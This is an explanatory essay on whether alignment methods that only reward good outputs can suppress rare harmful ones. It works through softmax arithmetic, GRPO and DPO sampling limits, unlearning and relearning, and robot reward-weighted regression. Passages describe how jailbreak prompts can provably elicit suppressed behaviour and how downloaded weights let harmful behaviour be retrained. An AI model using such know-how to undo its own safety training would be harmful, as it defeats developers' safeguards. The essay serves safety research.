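# Can alignment methods that never push down bad outputs suppress harmful behaviour?

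## How training raises or lowers the probability of an output

Alignment training is the stage of building a language model when developers change how likely it is to give each answer. By then the model has learned to write from an enormous body of text, much of it unpleasant, and can produce scams and malware as readily as recipes. Developers who want fewer scams can reward good answers, penalise bad ones, or do both. Some methods, including a family that began in robotics, raise the likelihood of chosen examples and never directly lower the likelihood of anything. This is called *positive-only training*. It can still reduce bad answers because probabilities sum to one, so making good answers more likely lowers the total probability of all other answers. It is less clear how large that reduction is for bad answers, and how reliable it is compared with an explicit penalty.

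The harmful answers that remain after safety training are often ones the model rarely gives. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the training. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it picked the most likely word at every step. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The exact percentages are uncertain because an automatic judge graded the answers, and even a small error rate produces false alarms over 10,000 samples.

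### The policy and its gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every candidate token, the *logit*, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For a candidate v with logit z_v,

π(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The distribution π is the model's *policy*. As a small example, a model asked to write a phishing email might have three possible answers: refuse (logit 2), change the subject (logit 1) or write the email (logit 0). The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One draw from the policy is a *sample*. The *log-likelihood* of an output is the logarithm of its probability, which for a long answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The softmax never returns exactly zero while the logits are finite, so changing the logits through training can make the phishing email very unlikely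 but not impossible.

To make an output y more likely, the trainer moves the logits along the gradient of log π(y). Since log π(y) = z_y − log Σ_u exp(z_u), the derivative is short:

∂ log π(y) / ∂z_v = 1[v = y] − π(v)

The term 1[v = y] equals 1 for the output y and 0 for all others. The update raises the logit of y, by smaller amounts as the probability of y approaches 1, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that output's current probability. Raising the refusal's probability in the example changes the three logits in the ratio +0.33, −0.24, −0.09.

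Training methods multiply this gradient by a weight, and a negative weight reverses every sign: the logit of y falls, and the other logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities. An update that explicitly lowers the likelihood of an output in this way is a *negative gradient*. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derived the same pattern for the tokens of a language model. (They differentiate π(y) and not its logarithm, which multiplies everything by π(y) and leaves the directions alone.)

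The formula assumes each logit can change independently. In a real network, the same parameters set the logits for every prompt, so an update on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers, sometimes in the wrong direction.

### Rewards, baselines and the reference model

The weights usually come from a *reward*, a number that grades an output. The reward can come from a person, a program that checks arithmetic, or a reward model trained on human judgements. A *weighted likelihood* objective multiplies each sampled output's log-probability by a weight that grows with its reward, then adds up the results. REINFORCE, the oldest method of this kind still in wide use, draws samples from the current model and, in its simplest form, uses the reward itself as the weight. Training is *on-policy* when the samples come from the current model and *off-policy* when they come from elsewhere,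 such as an older model or a written dataset.

Suppose that a reward model scores the refusal 0.9, the change of subject 0.6 and the phishing email 0.3, giving the email some credit for its fluency. The trainer samples each answer once. All three weights are positive, so the third sample raises the likelihood of the email. When the three updates are added together, the email's logit still rises by about 0.14, while the refusal's falls by about 0.3 (times the step size). By chance, the email made up a third of this batch, compared with 9% under the policy.

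Most trainers therefore subtract a *baseline*, typically the average reward, from each reward and use the signed difference, the *advantage*, as the weight. The average here is 0.6, so the advantages are +0.3, 0 and −0.3. Subtracting the average turns the email's low positive reward into a negative weight, so its logit now falls by 0.3. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the effect for rewards of 1 and 0. With a constant baseline C, a failed answer has a weight of −C instead of 0.

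Subtracting a baseline gives a negative weight to outputs with below-average reward, whether or not they are harmful. If the trainer used the policy's true average reward, 0.77, as the baseline, the harmless change of subject would also get a negative weight. If every answer in a batch is harmful, subtracting the batch average gives the least harmful answer a positive weight.

Averaged over on-policy samples, 1[v = y] − π(v) is π(v) − π(v), which is zero, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the expected update unchanged. The sign of a weight is therefore less fundamental than it looks. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this identity and two limits on it. First, actual updates use a finite number of samples, so adding the constant can change them, as in the unlucky batch above. Second, the identity may not hold for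 data from an earlier policy. If an old log contains the phishing email more often than the current model writes it, a constant positive weight on the whole log raises the email's probability again, because the model is then being trained to imitate the log.

Song and colleagues ran two systems on mathematics problems. The one without a baseline reached 24.75% accuracy, and the one with a baseline reached 24.16%. But the system without a baseline also trained on samples from slightly outdated copies of the model, so the comparison does not isolate the baseline's effect. Accuracy in mathematics is also a poor guide to how the probability of a rare harmful answer changes.

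Trainers often also keep the model close to a *reference model*, a frozen copy from before this stage. The *KL penalty* charges the policy for moving away, in proportion to the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). An answer that the policy now gives twice as often as the reference model did contributes log 2, or about 0.69, each time it comes up. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the policy that best trades reward against this penalty is

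π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1 between two answers, the odds of the worse one fall by a factor of about 22,000. That is a large reduction, but it starts from whatever the reference model already did, and for any finite reward it stops short of zero.

### Which methods contain a penalty

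The common methods differ in where their outputs come from and how they weight those outputs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO method, expresses the updates of several methods as a coefficient times the gradient of the log-likelihood. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts a longer list of methods by whether that coefficient can be negative.

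| Method | Outputs it trains on | Weight on the log-likelihood | Negative gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Written demonstrations | 1 | No |
| Best-of-n distillation | n samples per prompt | 1 for the best, 0 for the rest | No |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | Samples that a checker accepts or rejects | 1 if accepted, 0 if not | No |
| Reward-weighted regression | Samples from the current or an older model | exp(reward/β) | No |
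| REINFORCE with a baseline | Current samples | Reward minus baseline | Yes |
| PPO (proximal policy optimization) | Recent samples, often reused | Advantage, from a learned estimate of expected reward | Yes |
| GRPO (group relative policy optimization) | A group of samples per prompt | Reward minus group average, divided by the spread | Yes |
| DPO (direct preference optimization) | Pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer | Positive for one, negative for the other | Yes |
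| Gradient ascent | Text that the model should stop producing | −1 | Yes |

Gradient ascent increases the loss that supervised fine-tuning would decrease. The formulas of the penalty methods differ in ways that affect stability, but the sign of the update is enough to classify them.

Positive-only methods are in use today. *WHALE* (2026) trains a model by supervised learning on its own attempts that a checker has accepted, and discards the rest. Song and colleagues go further and use one likelihood loss with no negative weights for every stage of training, from pretraining on raw text to reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning stage weights each correct answer by one over the success rate and each incorrect answer by zero.

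A method's name does not always show whether it penalises bad outputs. That last rule is one version of an algorithm called MaxRL, whose other version subtracts a baseline and so penalises failures. Decugis and colleagues also list a rule that subtracts the average and then sets every negative result to zero, which makes it positive-only despite the baseline. Determining whether a training run included a penalty requires checking the numbers that multiplied the gradients.

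The KL penalty can also push a token's probability up or down. In *DeepSeekMath*, it adds β(π_ref/π − 1) to the weight of each sampled token, with β = 0.04. If a token has become more likely than under the reference model, this lowers its weight by less than 0.04. If training has cut a token's probability to a hundredth of its probability under the reference model, the penalty raises its weight by nearly 4. The penalty therefore works against the suppression of anything the reference model produced, but only when the token is sampled.

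On-policy penalties also depend on the bad output appearing in a sample. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers a bad output's probability only if the model produces that output during training. Otherwise the probability falls indirectly, because other outputs become more likely or a similar output is penalised. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. A harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear in fewer than 1% of such groups, and GRPO could not penalise it directly in the rest. For very rare outputs, an on-policy penalty method therefore behaves like a positive-only method most of the time. DPO and gradient ascent avoid this limit because the trainer can supply bad text from any source.

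### What "suppressed" can mean

A developer who says training has suppressed a behaviour may mean that the behaviour is rare in ordinary use, that attackers cannot elicit it, or that it is absent from the model. These claims need different evidence, and a method can succeed on one and fail on another.

How often a harmful answer appears in ordinary use depends on its probability and the number of requests. If the chance is one in a million per request, a service that handles a million requests a day will produce about one such answer a day, on average. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can show no failures in a small trial but still fail when it handles billions of requests. They forecast such failures from the requests that came closest to producing them. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rephrasings of a request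 could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a claim that harmful answers are rare holds only for the kind of requests used to support it.

Attackers use unusual prompts, such as jailbreaks, which are written to get round safety training. The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer when the attack is used. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, making harmful behaviour rare does not protect against such prompts. They describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part with a small share α. If the two parts write differently enough, then for any α above zero some prompt makes the model behave like the ill-behaved part.

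This happens because, under Bayes' rule, each sentence of the prompt that fits the bad part better multiplies the odds in that part's favour. If α is ten times smaller, the attacker needs only a somewhat longer prompt. The proof assumes that real models split into parts in this way, and it does not guarantee that the prompt will fit in the model's context window or that anyone will find it. It is a good reason not to infer safety under attack from a low rate of bad outputs in ordinary use, but a weaker reason to think that every defence must fail in practice.

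Absence is the strictest of these claims. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model that already has it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the word too freely and should reserve it for cases where the resulting model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data in question. Lowering the likelihood of certain outputs does not generally meet that standard, and neither does teaching the model to refuse. The standard is also hard to apply to many harms. For example, no definite set of documents gives a model the ability to write a convincing scam. A more practical check is the *relearning test*, in which testers train the model briefly on further material and see whether the old behaviour returns quickly.

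There is evidence that training leaves intact much of what it appears to remove. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. After most of them, the researchers could restore the supposedly forgotten classes by adjusting the network's internal features, which had survived the training. Image classifiers are much simpler than language models, so this result suggests only that the same could happen in language models.

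Even completely removing material from the training data does not guarantee that a model can't produce something like it. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something very similar, because models generalise from what else they have learned. How much the removal helps depends on what access someone has to the model. Someone who can only send requests to a hosted service has to find a prompt that works, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights can train the behaviour back in.

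## Working out what a positive-only update does to a bad output

A model with three possible outputs is enough to compare a reward with a penalty. Suppose a user asks for a phishing email. The model gives a good reply G (a refusal with useful advice) 60% of the time, a mediocre reply M (a vague change of subject) 39% of the time, and the harmful email H 1% of the time. Assume for now that training can change each output's logit independently.

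### One step on the logits

The model outputs G, and the trainer rewards it with a weight of 1 and a step size of 1. The update raises G's logit by 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 and lowers every other output's logit by that output's probability. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its logit change, divided by the sum of these products for all outputs.

| Output | Old probability | Logit change | Old probability × exp(change) | New probability |
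|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0.8951 | 76.6% |
| M | 0.39 | −0.39 | 0.2641 | 22.6% |
| H | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.85% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.1690 | 100% |

H falls from 1% to 0.85%, almost entirely because G grows and raises the total by 17%. H's own logit hardly changes. M falls by 42%, so H becomes more likely relative to M.

The same arithmetic gives the result of other single steps from the same starting point.

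| Update | G | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward a sampled G, weight 1 | 76.6% | 22.6% | 0.85% |
| Penalise a sampled H, weight −1 | 65.3% | 34.4% | 0.22% |
| Reward a sampled H, weight 0.1 | 59.4% | 39.4% | 1.16% |
| Reward a sampled M, weight 0.5 | 45.2% | 53.8% | 1.01% |

The penalty lowers the bad output H's logit by 0.99 and raises the other two by 0.60 and 0.39. H's probability falls from 1% to 0.0037/1.6730, or 0.22%. A weight of +0.1 instead raises H's logit by 0.099 and lowers the others by 0.060 and 0.039, so H's probability rises from 1% to 0.0110/0.9512, or 1.16%. Even a low positive score therefore makes a sampled output more likely.

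The last row is less obvious. Rewarding the harmless M makes H slightly *more* likely. M's gain comes mostly at the expense of G, the largest output, and H picks up a little of what G loses. For a small step that rewards an output y, the relative change in H's probability is the weight times

Σπ² − π(y) − π(H)

where Σπ² is the sum of all the squared probabilities, here 0.512. The expression is −0.098 when y is G and +0.112 when y is M. (The formula holds only for small steps. With a weight of 1, rewarding M would lower H to 0.94%.) Rewarding a good output therefore does not always lower each bad one.

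The rarer H is, the greater the penalty's advantage. Suppose G and H are the only outputs, with probabilities g and h. Rewarding G moves each logit by h, and penalising H moves each logit by g. At h = 1%, one penalty moves the logits 99 times as far as one reward. At h = 50%, the two updates are identical.

This comparison is for a single sample, and the model rarely samples H. If the three outputs have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and we average the update over everything the model might produce, each logit changes by π(v)(w(v) − w̄), where w̄ is the average weight, 0.796. One step takes H's probability to 0.96%. Subtracting a baseline leaves this expected step unchanged, because the large penalty on H is offset by how rarely H is sampled.

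### When positive weights suppress a bad output

Reward-weighted regression, like the robot-learning methods related to it, does more than take one small step. It draws outputs from the current policy and then fits a new policy to the weighted outputs as closely as it can. If the draws appear exactly in proportion to their probabilities, the new policy maximises

Σ π(a) · w(a) · log π_new(a)

A sum of this form is largest when the new probabilities are proportional to the numbers multiplying the logarithms. If the policy can represent any distribution, the solution is therefore

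π_new(a) = π(a) · w(a) / w̄

With the same weights, H falls from 1% to 0.01 × 0.1/0.796, or about 0.13%, in one round, while G rises to 75.4% and M falls to 24.5%. A second round takes H to 0.014%, and after five rounds its probability is about one in six million. No weight is ever negative, but an output's probability still falls whenever its weight is below the average, w̄. Dividing by w̄ therefore has much the same effect as subtracting a baseline in other methods.

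The zero point of the reward affects the result. Adding 1 to all three weights leaves their order and differences unchanged, but one round then reduces H only to 0.61%, because H's weight is now 61% of the average (1.1 out of 1.796) instead of 13% (0.1 out of 0.796). A weight of exactly zero would remove H in one round, at least if the policy can represent a probability of zero.

If the old policy is the reference model and each weight is exp(r/β), this formula gives the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which Rafailov and colleagues use to derive DPO. One exact round of positive-only training therefore reaches the policy that KL-regularised penalty methods aim for. Tajwar and colleagues say that the common methods share an optimum in theory, but that reaching it would take full data coverage and infinite computation. The sign of the weights matters because real training has limited data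 and computation.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that repeating the exact update leads to the best possible policy. Their proof also covers tasks with many steps, where w(a) becomes the expected return from taking action a in the current situation, and w̄ becomes the average return under the current policy. It has four parts:

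1. The average return never falls. In the three-output example it rises from 0.796 to 0.876 in the first round, and the gain equals the variance of the weights divided by their average.
2. Returns have an upper bound, so the rising averages approach a limit.
3. Near that limit, every action worse than the best loses ground to it by at least a fixed factor each round, so all the probability ends up on the best actions.
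4. The limiting returns satisfy Bellman's optimality equation, which only the returns of an optimal policy satisfy.

With finitely many situations and actions, the gap to the best return shrinks geometrically. The guaranteed speed depends on the best non-optimal action, which is M in the example, and H disappears much sooner. Štrupl and colleagues also ran the update from 100 random starting policies in a small grid world with four rooms, and it converged smoothly to the optimum.

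This is the best theoretical case for positive-only suppression, but it depends on strong assumptions. The starting policy must give every action some probability, because multiplying zero by a weight leaves zero. The data must come from the current policy, and the trainer must know the expected return of every action exactly. The policy must also be able to represent any distribution over actions, which rules out the approximations that a neural network makes. Štrupl and colleagues expect a policy with such approximations to converge to a local optimum at best.

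The proof also requires strictly positive rewards and allows only linear rescaling to make them positive, so it does not cover the exponential weights that language-model trainers often use. Štrupl and colleagues show that nonlinear transformations of the reward can change which policy is best. For example, suppose that one action always earns 0.6, while another earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average reward. But with weights of exp(reward/0.1), the first action gets an average weight of about 400 and the second about 11,000, so training favours the second. The problem does not arise when each output always earns the same reward.

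### What small batches change

Real trainers fit a finite batch. Suppose the trainer draws ten replies from the three-output model and fits them perfectly. There is a 90% chance that none of them is H. The fit then gives H a probability of zero, but it does the same to any good reply missing from the batch. For this reason, trainers usually stop well short of a perfect fit.

If the batch contains six Gs, three Ms and one H, the total weights are 6, 1.5 and 0.1. The fit then gives H 1.3%, more than it started with, even though H had the lowest score. These chance effects tend to average out over many batches, as long as one batch does not distort the next.

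Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that this proviso can fail. They studied a choice between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and used a constant baseline below zero. Subtracting a negative baseline raises both rewards, so a baseline of −1 gives the good action a weight of 2 and the bad one a weight of 1. Each time the policy samples the bad action, the update makes it more likely to sample that action again. Chung and colleagues proved that the policy has a positive probability of choosing the bad action forever. They also simulated 100 runs at each of three increasing step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs, respectively, converged on the bad action.

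These results are for the *natural* policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so rare samples cause very large changes. Chung and colleagues proved a convergence result for the ordinary gradient in the same two-action problem. The danger is therefore greatest when updates are large and batches are small. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the policy's expected reward as the baseline can ensure that the natural gradient converges to the best policy. Such a baseline makes some weights negative, so a strictly positive-only method cannot use it.

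### Outputs that training never samples

If H is not in the sample, the weighted likelihood contains no term for it, and the reward it would have received has no effect. H's probability can still change through normalisation and through parameters it shares with other outputs.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the effect of normalisation in a model with independent logits. An unsampled output i moves by

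Δz_i = −(η/N) · S · π(i)

where η is the step size, N is the number of samples, and S adds up the probabilities of the sampled outputs, each multiplied by its reward. In positive-only training S cannot be negative, so unsampled logits never rise. With penalties S can be negative, if the sampled failures carry enough probability, and every unsampled logit then rises, including those of harmful outputs. Positive-only training has a modest advantage here.

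The formula contains the output's probability but not its quality, so unsampled good outputs lose ground along with bad ones. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, worked out what this does to the total probability of good outputs, Q_good:

ΔQ_good = (η/N) · [(R_c − S) · Q_bad · A + (S − R_w) · Q_good · B + S · (Q_good · U_bad − Q_bad · U_good)]

R_c and R_w are the rewards for good and bad outputs. A is the sum of squared probabilities over the sampled good outputs, and B is the same sum over the sampled bad ones. U_good and U_bad are the corresponding sums over the unsampled good and bad outputs. The first two terms always help or have no effect, but the third can help or hurt.

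In the three-output example, count G and M as good, and set R_c to 1 and R_w to 0. If the batch contains only G, the first term is 0.00144 and the third is −0.00085, so the harmful share still falls, but by less than half as much as it would without the third term. If the batch contains only M, the terms are 0.00093 and −0.00137, and the harmful share rises. (Liu and colleagues differentiate the probability and not its logarithm, so the sizes differ from those in the earlier table.)

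Their remedy is to raise the number of answers sampled per prompt from 16 to 512, which shrinks the third term because fewer outputs remain unsampled. This protects good outputs but does much less to expose rare bad ones. A harmful reply with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear among 512 samples only 0.5% of the time.

There is evidence that real language models lose good outputs in this way. Plyusov and colleagues trained models on mathematics with GRPO and varied the number of answers per prompt. With eight answers, the model solved more problems at the first attempt than with two, but fewer when given 256 attempts at each problem. One would expect this if training had concentrated probability on the solutions it sampled often. Giving less weight to prompts that the model already answered well recovered some of the loss, raising the score with 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3% on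 one 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO also penalises failures, so this loss is not unique to positive-only training.

The effect of an update is harder to predict when outputs share parameters. The expression Σπ² − π(y) − π(H) is the inner product of the gradient that raises y and the gradient that raises H. If it is negative, a small step towards y makes H less likely. In a neural network, the gradients for two replies with similar wording, format or subject can have a positive inner product, in which case training on the good reply also makes the bad one more likely.

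Tajwar and colleagues fine-tuned two models, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, on only the preferred answer from each pair. In both models, the rejected answers became more likely along with the preferred ones. DPO, which penalises the rejected answers, made them less likely in both. The rejected answers were mostly ordinary, lower-quality replies that had much in common with the preferred ones. A refusal and a phishing email have less in common, so the effect may well be weaker or reversed for harmful requests. Still, the experiment shows that a trainer cannot assume a bad output has become less likely just because the good one has become more likely.

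### On-policy penalties have the same limit

Methods with a penalty do not escape this problem if they train on-policy, because they can directly penalise only what the model samples.

Suppose that GRPO trains the three-output model with eight samples per prompt, and that a checker accepts only G. Plyusov and colleagues derive the chance that a group of samples changes the policy while missing a particular rare output. They do this for rare correct answers, but the same counting works for harmful ones:

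(1 − h)^N − g^N − (1 − g − h)^N

The first term is the chance that no sample is H. The other two terms remove the groups in which every answer gets the same reward, since GRPO learns nothing from those. With g = 0.60, h = 0.01 and N = 8, the result is 0.905, so in about nine groups out of ten GRPO updates the policy without directly penalising the phishing email.

At lower probabilities the direct penalty almost vanishes. If H has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a run of 10,000 samples misses it with probability 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. The same model, used 100 million times, would produce H about 1,000 times. For uses with different failure probabilities p₁ to p_n, Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one failure as

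1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

If each use has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing H, the chance of H appearing at least once is about 10% over 10,000 uses and over 99.99% over a million. Training on 10,000 samples can therefore miss H, just as a small test can.

Zhu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems, for 8,192 answers per batch. An output with a probability of 1 in 100,000 on every prompt would appear in about 8% of such batches. A long training run would eventually sample it, but each penalty makes the next one less likely. In a model with only two possible outputs and a step size of 1, one penalty cuts H's probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 740,000. The model would then need about 740,000 more samples, on average, to produce H again.

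Positive-only training slows down as well. In the same two-output model, each reward for G lowers the log-odds of H by 2h, so the steps shrink as H becomes rarer. Halving H from 1% takes about 50 steps, and halving it from 1 in 100,000 takes about 50,000. Real optimisers rescale their steps and real networks share parameters, so these counts don't predict how long real training would take. They do show that neither kind of on-policy training does much to directly suppress an output that the model almost never gives.

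### Supplying the bad output

With DPO or gradient ascent, a trainer can supply H in the training data instead of waiting for the model to produce it. In the two-output model, each penalty on a supplied H divides its odds by about seven. Repeated penalties of this strength can also damage other outputs. The lowest weight a positive-only method can give a supplied H is zero, which is the same as leaving it out.

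Such examples usually come from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Testers look for prompts that make H more likely, which takes much less sampling than repeating a prompt on which H is rare. If a prompt raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, getting one takes about 100 draws instead of 100,000. Jones and colleagues automated the search for prompts by having a model without the usual safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances.

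Attack prompts are useful for positive-only training too. Suppose an attack makes the model write the phishing email half the time and refuse the other half. One unit step that rewards the refusal lowers the email's probability from 50% to 27%, and one that penalises the email has the same effect. Positive-only training can therefore suppress the email here without a negative weight, using only the attack prompt and a good reply to it. Neither calculation shows what happens on other prompts, which depends on the shared parameters.

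Supplied examples also have to resemble what the model would do. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared ways of obtaining examples of rare behaviours from a small language model. Plain sampling gives perfectly representative examples, but finding each example of a behaviour with probability p takes 1/p draws on average. They generated a billion short responses to serve as a reliable standard and labelled them for seven behaviours, such as swearing or including a Chinese character. They built 21 tasks in which the behaviour's probability ranged from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000.

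No method closely reproduced the model's spontaneous examples of a behaviour using little compute. Writing a system prompt that asks for the behaviour took little compute, but the results differed greatly from the spontaneous examples, and using more than about 100,000 model calls brought little improvement. Fine-tuning on real examples caught up with prompting after about a million calls and kept improving, but someone first had to find those examples by sampling. The model was small, and simple text patterns defined the behaviours. Xun and colleagues expect methods that fail in this setting to do worse in harder ones. If a supplied phishing email is unlike the ones the model would write unprompted, penalising it affects those only indirectly, through normalisation and shared parameters.

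## Reading the record of robots trained on reward-weighted trials

Since about 2007, robotics researchers have used positive-only training, which never directly lowers the likelihood of a bad movement, to teach robot arms to catch a ball in a cup, flip pancakes and return table tennis balls. The robot tries a movement several times with small variations, and the trainer then refits the policy to those trials, counting the successful ones more heavily. This is *EM policy search*, which is named after the expectation-maximization algorithm in statistics. Peters and Kober (2009) call it "reward-weighted imitation" because the robot in effect imitates its own best attempts.

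### Treating reward as the probability of success

The theory comes from Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an older learning rule, Hinton's relative payoff procedure, which can make large changes to a policy where gradient methods take small steps. They identified conditions under which these changes always raise the average reward. Their proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit statistical models with hidden variables.

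Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters (2013), in *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics*, set out the version that roboticists use. Imagine that each trial τ ends in a "success" event with a probability proportional to its reward R(τ). The event is a mathematical device that turns the problem of earning more reward into the problem of making success more probable. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run some trials with the current policy p_θ and record the reward of each.
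2. Work out which trials a success would probably have come from (the E-step). By Bayes' rule, the answer is q(τ) ∝ R(τ) · p_θ(τ). The trials already come from p_θ, so each one simply gets a weight proportional to its reward.
3. Choose the new parameters θ′ that maximise the weighted likelihood Σ R(τ) · log p_θ′(τ) (the M-step).

The guarantee rests on Jensen's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the average reward J of any new policy:

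log J(θ′) ≥ Σ q(τ) · log [ p_θ′(τ) · R(τ) / q(τ) ]

With the q from step 2, the two sides are equal when θ′ = θ, so any new policy that raises the right-hand side also raises the average reward. This holds only approximately when a handful of trials replaces the full sum.

For example, suppose a robot throws a ball at 4, 5, 6 and 7 metres per second and earns rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The policy is a Gaussian (a bell curve) over speeds. An unweighted fit has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. A fit weighted by reward has a mean of 6.53 and a standard deviation of 0.62, so the next throws will be faster and less varied.

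The throw at 4 m/s has no influence on the weighted fit. The trainer could delete it from the log, or replace it with a throw that broke the robot's wrist, and get the same policy. Yet the probability of a throw below 4 m/s still falls from 9% to about 1 in 50,000, because the bell curve moves away from slow throws and narrows. The other tail changes much less. The probability of a throw above 8 m/s, which the robot never tried, falls from 1.3% to 0.9%. The suppression comes from the shape of the policy, which makes throws rare if they are far from the successful ones, whether or not they are bad.

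### Why the weights cannot be negative

A negative reward has no meaning as a probability, and the logarithm in the bound is undefined for it. Negative weights can also move the mean far from anything the robot has tried. Suppose the trainer gives a throw at 5 m/s a weight of 1 and a throw at 4 m/s a weight of −0.9. With a fixed spread, the best-fitting mean is (5 − 3.6)/0.1, or 14 m/s. If the second weight is −1.1, there is no best fit, since moving the mean further away always improves the objective. Non-negative weights keep the new mean within the range of movements the robot has already made, which matters when a wild movement can damage the machine.

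Policy-gradient methods can use negative weights because they take only a small step before collecting new trials, but the trainer has to choose the step size. Kober and Peters (2010), in *Policy search for motor primitives in robotics*, call this setting hard to tune and essential for good performance. EM policy search needs no step size because each refit moves directly to the best solution for the weighted trials.

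Many natural rewards are negative, such as minus the distance from a target. If the rewards have a lower limit, the trainer can subtract it from each reward. Otherwise the usual solution is an exponential weight, exp(βR), which is positive for any reward. Deisenroth and colleagues describe β as a control on greediness. For two trials with rewards of −1 and −3, the better trial gets about seven times the weight of the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times when β = 5.

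Exponential weights also stop the fit from depending on where the reward scale sets zero, as it does when plain rewards are the weights. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the exponential weights by the same factor, which leaves the fit unchanged. Exponential weights still favour actions that occasionally earn a very high reward, but Deisenroth and colleagues report that this does not reduce performance in moderately noisy systems.

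### From regression to a ball in a cup

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, made the method practical for robot arms. Their policy had to convert a desired acceleration of the hand into a command for each joint. It was a Gaussian whose mean was a linear function of features of the robot's situation. For such a policy, the M-step is a weighted linear regression with an exact solution:

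θ_new = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀWY

Φ contains the features recorded at each attempt, Y the robot's commands, and W the weights. An attempt with cost c gets a weight of τ · exp(−τc), and the algorithm adjusts τ in every round. In a small example, adjusting τ made learning about four times faster.

Peters and Schaal tested *reward-weighted regression* only in simulation. An arm with three joints learned in about two hours to give nearly the same commands as the mathematically optimal controller. An arm with seven joints trained for about six hours and followed paths almost as accurately, though its commands were further from the optimum. Peters and Kober later ran the method on a physical Mitsubishi arm with seven joints, which traced a figure of eight. The random variation in its movements was too small to see, and it was almost as accurate as a conventional controller.

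These tasks give a reward at every moment. Catching a ball gives one only at the end of a long movement, and Kober and Peters developed *PoWER* (Policy learning by Weighting Exploration with the Returns) for such cases. Earlier methods added fresh random noise to the motor commands at every time step. Much of that noise averages out because a heavy arm cannot follow it, and the rest strains the machine. PoWER instead varies the parameters that define the whole movement, so that each trial is a smooth variation on the last. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Kober and Peters give a simplified update. If the noise ε stays fixed during a trial, it amounts to

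θ_new = θ + Σ εR / Σ R

The new movement is the old one plus the reward-weighted average of the variations. PoWER also reuses earlier trials, but Kober and Peters recommend keeping only the best, roughly as many as there are parameters, because the many poor trials each have a small positive weight and would together bias the update. A method that can't push away from failures therefore benefits from discarding most of them.

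The best-known result comes from Ball-in-a-Cup, a children's game in which a player swings a ball on a 40-centimetre string and catches it in a cup. Kober and Peters guided a Barrett arm through the movement once by hand. The robot copied the movement accurately but missed the cup by several centimetres. PoWER then adjusted 217 parameters, 31 for each of the seven joints. The robot first caught the ball after 42 to 45 trials, caught it regularly after about 75, and succeeded every time after 100.

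Physical robots learned several other tasks with similar methods. The figures below for the first two tasks come from Kober and Peters, and the rest come from Deisenroth and colleagues.

| Task | Method | Negative weights? | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-a-Cup | PoWER | No | 100 | Caught the ball every time |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | PoWER | No | 65 | Swung it up and held it there |
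| Flipping a pancake | Reward-weighted regression | No | 50 | Flipped and caught it |
| Throwing darts | Kernel version of the same | No | 200–300 | Landed within 10 cm of the target |
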